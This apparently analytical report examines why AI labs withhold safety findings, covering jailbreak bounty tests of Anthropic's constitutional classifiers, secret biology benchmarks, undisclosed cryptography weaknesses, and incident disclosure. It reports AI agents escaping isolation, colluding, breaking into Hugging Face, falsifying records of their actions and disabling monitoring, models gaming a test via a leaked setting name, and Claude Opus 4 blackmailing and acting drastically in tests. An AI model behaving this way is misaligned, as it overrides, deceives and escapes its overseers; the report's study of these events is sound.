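The technique's history also suggests that secrecy would not have protected it for long. Tan and colleagues, who named it, were working on it at the same time as Wichers and colleagues and a third team. If Anthropic had kept its work private, competitors could still have read about the method in the same month.

People who work at leading labs told Albergotti that secrecy does little to slow AI progress and that companies might as well publish, because researchers change jobs so often. According to Zeki Data, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If these people take their knowledge of training methods with them, secrecy gives a lab only a short lead over its nearest rivals. It keeps the methods from academics, government evaluators and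 more distant companies for longer, because they hire fewer of the people who know them.

Hassabis disagrees with the staff view. He told Albergotti that the retreat from open research is helping to slow AI down, and that slower progress may be a good thing because society has so much to work out first. This is the best public-interest argument for secrecy about capabilities. It is weaker for a method such as inoculation prompting, which would give a rival some protection but probably very little speed. It is strongest for a lab's training tasks and its exact mixture of rewards, which could improve a rival's model in almost every respect. However, outside evaluators would need those same details to judge how the lab's own models turned out.

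## Misuse as a reason for withholding safeguard details and dangerous findings

Labs also withhold safety work because somebody might use it to cause harm. This reason would apply even to a lab with no competitors. Someone who wants a model's help with a chemical weapon can plan their requests to get around the lab's safeguards if they know exactly what those safeguards detect. They need to succeed only once, even if they fail hundreds of times, so the lab has to stop every serious attempt. A lab also can't take back a harmful detail after publishing it, whereas it can still release a harmless one that it withheld at first.

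Some findings are dangerous even if they don't help anyone get around a safeguard, because they amount to instructions for harm. To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers need difficult questions about making weapons, along with the correct answers. Publishing those answers could teach people what the lab is trying to stop its model from teaching.

Labs can cite the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold the design of their own safeguards, the contents of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses they have just found in other people's systems. These cases differ mainly in who, if anyone, can repair the damage. A lab can retrain its own safeguard after someone learns how to beat it. If a recipe for a weapon leaks from a test, nobody can undo the leak. A weakness in another organisation's software can usually be fixed, but the lab has to rely on other people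 to apply the fix.

Labs can also cite safety to cover other motives. METR thought Anthropic's one redaction for "public safety reasons" really protected the company's operational security. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities because it might look hostile.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published a lot about one of its main safeguards against weapons misuse. Constitutional classifiers are separate models that check what people ask Claude and what Claude answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe building them to stop "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that making a weapon takes many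 steps and a novice can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so occasional scraps of information are much less dangerous than reliable help throughout.

The researchers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. (This is a different document from Claude's constitution.) A model without safety training then writes example questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and rephrase these examples, add known styles of attack and harmless conversations, and train the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other scores Claude's answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. If a new danger appears, the researchers can rewrite the list and generate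 new training data.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype safeguard by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product.

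A second version was much more practical. In automated tests, Claude refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks with the new classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the human attackers in the first test had targeted only the prototype. The automated attacks included some styles absent from the classifiers' training data, but Anthropic chose all of the attacks.

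Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system. The new classifiers read each answer together with the question that prompted it, instead of judging the two separately. To save money, a very simple classifier called a probe checks every exchange first. It reads Claude's own internal activity, which Claude has already computed, so it costs almost nothing. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two judgements:

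final score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (larger classifier's score).

The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger kind of classifier on everything. Anthropic ran it silently on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Human testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts.

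The new design clearly uses less compute, but the other two improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they also report that a rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the new architecture. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with the roughly four expected at the older design's rate, and a difference that small could partly be luck.

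Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends on who they are. Participants in the bounty programme also found none in an intermediate version of the system, but expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote and wrote that no defence is perfectly robust.

### What Anthropic left out

Sharma and colleagues wrote that they "omit certain details to preserve system security", without listing them, but they published the full constitutions, the templates for the classifiers' prompts and the formula that the training minimises. Cunningham and colleagues went further by publishing the weights in the score above and describing two kinds of weakness in the older design. In their main text, they explain how they chose the cut-off scores, which determine what the system blocks, but do not give the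 values. Anthropic has also not released the trained classifiers.

Anthropic has published most of the design but withheld the parts needed to run an exact copy. This makes sense as a defence, because someone with a copy could try millions of requests unnoticed and send Claude only the one that worked. Without a copy, they have to practise on the real system, where Anthropic can see the failed attempts and close the account. But academics who want to check the 95% figure also need a copy, or at least permission to attack the real system.

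A competitor could save money by copying the cheaper design. Anthropic published it anyway, which suggests that competition was not its main reason for withholding the rest.

### A biology test with secret questions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes TroubleshootingBench, a test of the practical knowledge that biologists pick up in the lab and rarely write down. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They wrote three questions about each procedure. In each question, a realistic mistake makes the experiment fail, and the model has to say what went wrong.

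Astra answered 48.44% of the 156 questions correctly, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused. OpenAI had given the same test to 12 independent experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold for concern. Astra did better than most of the experts, although the 80th percentile of 12 people depends heavily on the two or three highest scores.

OpenAI disclosed how it made the test, how many questions it has, and how people and models scored. It kept the procedures, questions and answers secret, saying it wanted to avoid contamination from training data. It did not say that the questions were dangerous. They may be, because a novice with a textbook lacks this sort of practical knowledge, but a collection of ordinary laboratory procedures may be no more dangerous than many manuals already in print. An outsider can't tell whether misuse would be a good additional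 reason for secrecy.

OpenAI believes the test may be "approaching saturation", meaning it may soon stop distinguishing between better and worse models, and is considering retiring it. But Astra still got about half the questions wrong. Perhaps many of the questions it missed are ambiguous or have faulty answers, but readers can't check this because the questions are secret.

Another test in the same card had a flaw that outsiders would have had little chance of finding, because the data was proprietary. OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without saying how many correct answers there were. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because the name of a setting on the test computer contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts, reported it and retired the test. Astra scored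 zero, so the leak did not raise the released model's score.

A lab can keep its test questions secret and still describe its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a framework for documenting such evaluations, because good documentation makes third-party review possible. Outsiders can also write their own secret questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests on Astra before its release, so OpenAI's scores are not the only evidence about the model.

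### The weaknesses in encryption

OpenAI also tested Astra on recently disclosed software flaws. Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks. OpenAI did not describe these flaws in the card, but said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. This is normal practice in computer security, and it works well when a small group of people can fix the software.

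A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, is much harder to fix because thousands of organisations may use the same algorithm. Anthropic has published such weaknesses when they affected no production system. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

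On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that the labs were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had unpublished findings. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

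The companies said they had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact timeline of their discoveries. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

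*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) added that Google had made similar but less progress. According to VandeHei, the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

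Accounts differ on whether the labs agreed to stop. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused (published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no pause in their statement. The sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a right to see significant findings first.

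OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so it might want a weakness kept secret either to give people time to fix it or to read other people's messages. Nothing public shows that it has the second motive here, and it has urged everyone to change to safer encryption. A right to see findings first would still give it a choice that the public could not observe.

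### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts delaying the release of some results but objects to slowing the research itself. She welcomed cooperation between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and called responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a weakness and respond (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Other countries and labs can make the same mathematical discoveries, so a pause in research might only mean that an adversary makes them first. She also argued that cryptography became strong through decades of open inquiry, peer review and attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on the company.

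Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly. Their published position, to keep looking for weaknesses and restrict the results, fits her distinction well, but a pause at the NSA's request would not.

Withholding the mathematics is unusually easy to justify here because defenders can act without it. If the labs are right, an organisation that moves to the post-quantum standards will be safe from these weaknesses even if it never learns what they were. Attackers would benefit much more than defenders from the details, and a foreign agency could work out where to look from just the name of an algorithm.

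The withheld information has some value to defenders. Most organisations can't replace all their encryption at once, so they would like to know which systems to change first. The official descriptions don't help much. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

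Misuse is a weaker reason for withholding the dates when weaknesses were discovered. A precise timeline might reveal something about how quickly the models work, but giving only the month of each discovery would reveal much less and would let the public judge whether the labs reported the weaknesses promptly.

### Should a safeguard stay safe when people know how it works?

Goldwasser's appeal to open scrutiny belongs to a long tradition. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Only the key should need to be secret, because it is easier to change than the whole system. Cryptographers who follow this principle publish their designs, invite strangers to break them, and come to trust a design after capable people have tried for years and failed.

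Critics of the labs can make the same demand of AI safeguards. A company that reports blocking 95% of attacks has chosen the attacks, the grading method and when to stop testing. It may also have made an honest mistake that an outsider would notice quickly. Sharma and colleagues found such a mistake during their bounty programme, when an apparent universal jailbreak depended on an error in how they had installed the classifiers. The classifiers flagged the harmful text correctly, but the system kept sending it for a short while. Secrecy may also protect a bad safeguard for longer than a good one, because determined attackers will keep probing after friendly critics give up.

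Labs can reply that a machine-learning safeguard has nothing quite like a key. An attacker who knows exactly how a good cipher works still faces too many possible keys to try them all. A classifier learns from examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and nobody can prove that it does so correctly in every case. It will probably misjudge some harmful requests, and a full description of the classifier, or especially a copy, makes those requests easier to find. Retraining is a less complete fix than changing a key, because two classifiers trained on similar data may share some mistakes.

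This reply is convincing for the trained classifier and its cut-off scores, but it doesn't justify hiding everything else. Anthropic itself partly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, publishing most of the design and keeping secret a component that functions somewhat like a key. The reply also concedes that if a safeguard would fail once attackers understood it well, its safety depends on how long the secret lasts. Employees leave, hackers steal files and attackers learn from experience, so a lab that relies on secrecy should say so when it tells the public how strong its safeguard is.

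Delayed disclosure is a reasonable compromise. In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, before publishing. The deadline stops a company from using secrecy to avoid the repair. Anthropic did something similar when it described the weaknesses of its older classifiers along with their replacement, though it had not committed to a date.

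Ninety days would be far too short for the encryption weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many governments and banks will take longer. Somebody may also have recorded encrypted messages years ago, hoping to read them later, and new encryption can't protect those copies. But the two companies could promise to publish the mathematics once most important systems have moved, or to let an independent panel decide when it is safe. Their statement contains no date or condition for publication, so the delay could become permanent.

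Delaying publication works badly for test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, because a working method for making a pathogen more harmful will probably be as dangerous in five years as it is now. A lab can safely publish old questions only if the danger came from the model's answers or from contamination, not from the questions themselves.

### Finding out whether a detail helps attackers

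People arguing about secrecy often assume, without testing it, that a detail is useful to attackers. Sharma and colleagues told the participants in their bounty programme about the system's architecture, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This is mild evidence that an outline of the design is safe to publish. But all the participants received the outline, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without it.

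A better experiment would randomly divide equally skilled testers into two groups and give the detail to only one. If the informed group found vulnerabilities faster, the lab would have a good reason to withhold it. Cunningham and colleagues already use two suitable measures, the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and the hours it takes to find one. But serious vulnerabilities are rare. Testers found only one in about 198,000 attempts on the latest system, so it might take millions of attempts to detect even a doubling of their success rate. Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing a weaker version of the safeguard or counting partial successes. They could also give the detail to half of a group of AI attackers, which OpenAI already uses to test its models.

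Labs could also look for evidence in their own logs. Anthropic could check whether the kinds of attack that Cunningham and colleagues described became more common or more successful after their paper appeared in January 2026. An increase would not prove that the paper caused it, since attackers might have discovered the same methods themselves. The evidence would be stronger if other kinds of attack had not increased at the same time.

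A dangerous-capability test should be compared with what people can already find. Researchers could give some novices the answers to harmless laboratory questions, give others only the internet and textbooks, and see which group does better at a related but safe experiment. For the encryption weaknesses, a few cleared cryptographers could be told only the name of an affected algorithm and try to find the flaw with current models. If they found it within days, even the name would be worth hiding. If they also found it quickly without the name, other countries could probably do the same, and secrecy would give defenders very little extra time.

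## Legal and reputational exposure as a reason for withholding incidents

Labs openly cite misuse and competition as reasons for withholding safety work. They say much less about lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, though observers and former staff suspect that these risks also lead labs to keep work private, especially accounts of internal incidents. An incident report that contains nothing useful to rivals or attackers could still show customers, regulators and a court what went wrong and who knew about it.

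### Who gives this reason

In METR's reviews, Anthropic justified its redactions by the risk of misuse and by commercial sensitivity, not by the risk of being sued. However, its policy on risk reports allows redactions that protect the company's legal rights, even in the copy given to outside reviewers. These rights probably include attorney-client privilege, which keeps a company's confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court. The company can lose this privilege by showing those discussions to an outsider. A company can protect the privilege without wanting to hide an incident, but it can also ask its lawyers to run an investigation so that more of the record stays confidential.

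Anthropic discussed its legal and political risks at length in its S-1, the registration statement for its planned share sale, which became public in October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages covered threats to the business. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a further warning that the company's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". With this warning, Anthropic acknowledged that being outspoken about danger can hurt a company, but not that it keeps findings private to avoid that harm.

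Former staff have described concerns about reputation more than fear of lawsuits. A former OpenAI policy researcher told one critic that papers needed more and more approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that OpenAI's now-defunct Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. Former Google DeepMind scientists described a reluctance to release papers that made Gemini look bad. Outside researchers, Delaney and colleagues, suggested that a company might avoid some safety research because a court could later use it.

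The labs' silence about liability is weak evidence that it doesn't influence them. A lab that withheld a finding for fear of a lawsuit would be unwise to say so in writing, because the explanation could itself become evidence. In a case outside AI, Google found in March 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private details from up to 500,000 accounts, but it did not tell the public at the time. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that October that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google said that it had found no evidence of misuse and that the case had not met its thresholds for notifying users. A similar memo from a frontier lab would be direct evidence of a legal motive, but a lab is unlikely to publish one voluntarily.

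### How a finding becomes evidence

A person who sues an American company can usually demand its relevant internal documents, including unpublished research. To prove negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. An internal study that predicted the harm makes this much easier. It may also raise the damages. California allows extra, punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety, which requires proof of what its managers knew. Knowledge also matters in claims of deception, because a company that wrongly assures customers its product is safe may have made an honest mistake, but not if its staff had told it otherwise.

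Suppose two labs each release a chatbot that occasionally encourages people to stop taking their medicine. The first lab looks for the problem, finds it in one conversation in 2,000, writes a report and starts work on a fix. The second never looks. If both chatbots then hurt someone, the second lab can say that it had no idea. The first lab behaved better, but its report is damaging because it proves that the lab knew about the problem.

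A company's knowledge of a danger can decide whether a court holds it liable. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The claim was for public nuisance, which California is now also claiming against OpenAI.

A court may still find a lab negligent for failing to test its product, because it can ask what a reasonable developer *should* have known. A lab that did test and found a problem can also cite its fix as evidence of care. These two facts weaken the incentive to avoid testing, but they don't remove it, because it is hard for a plaintiff to prove what testing would have found, particularly when only the company has the data.

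Keeping a study unpublished protects a company only partly. A lawsuit is less likely because fewer people learn of the problem, but anyone who does sue may obtain the study. Never doing the study gives more protection. So if liability matters to labs, it should reduce both how much they research harm from their products and how much of that research they publish. The scarcity of company papers on such harm fits this prediction, though it has other possible explanations.

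After an employee leaked Meta's research on Instagram and teenagers in 2021, dozens of American states sued the company and cited its internal findings. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported claims by current and former employees that Meta's lawyers had then begun to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety. The employees' claims concern virtual reality rather than frontier AI, but they show how a company could respond to a damaging leak by producing fewer documents that could leak.

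### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented serious incident at a frontier lab began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to be isolated. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and many of these looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

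These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. The three researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised that it had lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The attack had wound down around 12 July, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face already knew what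 had happened by then, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the incident quiet.

OpenAI went on to disclose things that Hugging Face could not have known. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI described earlier incidents during training and a later attack by agents on its own infrastructure. It had already invited in the outside investigators, who started work a week before the talk, as one of them recalled in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They published their report on 26 August, and OpenAI released its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

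The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. They read about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, relying heavily on AI because of the volume. Agents had joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some had also worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Without the investigators, the public would have known that OpenAI's agents had broken into a company, but probably much less about why.

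Under the agreement, the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

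The limits on the investigation's scope may matter more than the redactions. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. A court would probably be most interested in these matters, because they bear on whether staff had been warned and how well they responded. This does not prove that lawyers chose the scope, since six days was hardly enough to understand the agents and OpenAI had discussed some of the excluded incidents publicly. But the investigation revealed much more about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's.

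A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. The commenter wanted OpenAI to offer the sort of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

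Fear of exposure also affected the investigators. Wijk and colleagues wrote that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting researchers in after a serious incident. They said this concern had influenced their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Even an unpaid reviewer may therefore soften a report to protect future access, and readers can't see where this happened.

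### The legal consequences

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that its public assurances about safety were misleading. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

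Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. He argues that the company could have foreseen the attack partly because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites its disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise.

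The lawsuit's use of that last piece of research ought to worry anyone who wants labs to publish. Labs have usually felt able to release general results of this kind, but another lab's lawyers could now point to the lawsuit when they review a similar paper. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack.

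But Bonta, the California Attorney General, also uses OpenAI's secrecy against it. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI also told his office about more than 80 times during testing when it had, in Bonta's words, "lost control" of its agents. That phrase could cover anything from a brief escape to a serious attack. Still, OpenAI evidently knew of many more such cases than it had described in public.

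Other states had made similar demands and accusations. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of states called for more information about the attack. In June, before the attack, the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. If Florida can prove this, the company's mistake will have been to ignore or hide the warnings, but the state could use them against the company in court only because somebody had voiced them.

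CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

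Openness doesn't fully explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are in trouble. Breaking into another company is serious, and prosecutors and regulators might have acted on much less information. OpenAI's disclosures probably made California's case easier to write, but nobody can say whether the state would have sued without them.

### Do labs disclose only what others can already see?

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update is probably the frankest explanation a lab has given of a mistake in training a released model. The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. Users complained and posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

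In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery under control. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific pre-release test for flattery, launched the update anyway.

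OpenAI's explanation of why an update had made its model flattering included details of how it built and ran the model, which labs seldom publish. OpenAI also admitted that it had released the update after its own testers raised doubts, which a plaintiff could use against it in court. Concern about liability did not prevent the disclosure. But millions of people had already used the model, so OpenAI could not have denied the failure and had much to gain from showing that it understood the cause.

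OpenAI's figures on users in distress are harder to explain this way, because nobody outside the company could have calculated them. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI was then reporting 800 million weekly users, so these percentages meant about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

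The subject was already public, however. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI published the estimates alongside claims that a new version of its model gave far fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations, which fits the former policy researcher's remark that OpenAI preferred to publish a problem together with a solution. The release also counts against the simple theory that labs withhold whatever could hurt them in court, because OpenAI was still defending the lawsuit when it published figures showing it knew how common such conversations were.

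Labs have also disclosed failures that outsiders had little chance of discovering. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in tests before any customer had reported such behavior. OpenAI disclosed in October that its internal agents could disable monitoring. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, it also reported that an accidental clue had spoiled one of its biology tests. In its August risk report, Anthropic described several of its own failures, including a security incident that it contained within 90 minutes of learning about it.

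Visibility doesn't fully determine whether a lab discloses an incident, but it seems to affect how soon and how fully. OpenAI explained the flattering update within about a week and brought in outside investigators for the Hugging Face attack within three weeks. By contrast, readers usually learn of purely internal failures from a passage in a long technical document that the lab publishes on its own schedule. OpenAI reported more than 80 incidents to California, which suggests that many internal failures are never described publicly. We can't work out what share of these failures labs disclose, because we don't know how many there are.

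### Bad publicity

Press coverage of Claude's misbehaviour gave labs a reason to regret publishing. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action in tests where its users were doing something seriously wrong. If it had suitable tools and instructions that encouraged initiative, it might lock users out of their computers or email journalists and the police. Anthropic described this as one of the "concerning extremes" of the model's behaviour. VentureBeat soon reported a backlash against the company, and some readers thought Anthropic had intended the behaviour.

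The same system card described the blackmail, and many articles presented it as unique to Claude. People who follow AI safety complained that the press was punishing Anthropic for research that other companies either hadn't done or hadn't published. Anthropic's later study of 16 models partly corrected that impression of Claude, but it also led to further alarming headlines.

The August 2026 risk report got similar treatment. The Next Web headlined one article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Further down, the publication acknowledged that nobody had taken Anthropic's model weights or reached customer data in the separate security incident. It also explained that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk out of caution, though the company believed its arguments probably still supported the lower estimate. The headline was not necessarily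 unfair, but a company that had published a vaguer report would not have received it.

The commercial damage seems to have been limited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Sales might have grown faster without the headlines about blackmail in a fictional office, but customers didn't abandon the company over them. Anthropic also kept publishing such studies.

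In September 2026 a former Google DeepMind spokesperson described limits on discussing extinction risk. Hunter-Torricke, another former communications executive at the company, had already criticised his own work there. In TIME's *He Did PR for Zuckerberg, Musk and Google*, he said of his years promoting technology companies, "I only told half the story." Communications staff are well placed to know what a company tells journalists, but they may know little about which research papers it blocks.

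DeepMind's public record makes a complete ban hard to believe. In April 2025 the company released a 145-page safety paper that discussed existential risks and suggested that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The paper warned that such AI could "permanently destroy humanity" (Fortune, 2025). Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority (Fortune, 2026).

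Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* described an older case in which the company distanced itself from a paper on AI wiping out humanity. Marcus Hutter, a senior DeepMind researcher, had written the paper with colleagues at Oxford. DeepMind may have disliked the conclusion, or it may have been correcting the record, since Hutter also held a university post.

A company could publish a technical paper about extinction and still tell its press officers to avoid the subject. Such a rule would affect what the public hears from the company far more than what researchers can read. The rule would make the company less open, but it would not show that DeepMind suppresses safety findings.

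### When hiding an incident costs more

The usual argument against concealing an incident is that it will come out anyway and the cover-up will make things worse. Google's experience supports this. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the Google+ flaw, shareholders sued, arguing that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had described security problems to investors as a risk when it already knew of one. An appeal court allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

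However, a company deciding in advance has to consider the chance that nobody will ever find out. Suppose disclosure now would cost it an amount *c*, exposure later would cost *k* times as much, and the probability of exposure is *p*. Concealment is cheaper on average whenever

*p* × *k* < 1.

If being exposed would do a lab three times as much damage as disclosing an incident itself, concealment does less expected harm to the lab unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. When agents break into another company, exposure is almost certain, so an honest account is clearly the less damaging choice. When a model misbehaves in an internal test that five people saw, the chance might be very low. Labs that reasoned this way would produce roughly the disclosures we see, with prompt and detailed accounts of visible incidents and much less about the others. People at a lab may also want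 to be honest or want others to learn from a mistake, which may explain some of the exceptions.

Incidents that a lab withholds may still come out, because staff leave for other labs or speak to journalists, and lawsuits such as California's can force companies to hand over internal records. Selling shares to the public adds legal risk. The State of AI points out that Anthropic's talk of existential danger used to be good for its brand, but the warnings in its S-1 are legal statements to investors, and the company can be liable if they are wrong. The Google+ case suggests that it could also be liable for describing as a possibility something that has already happened in testing.

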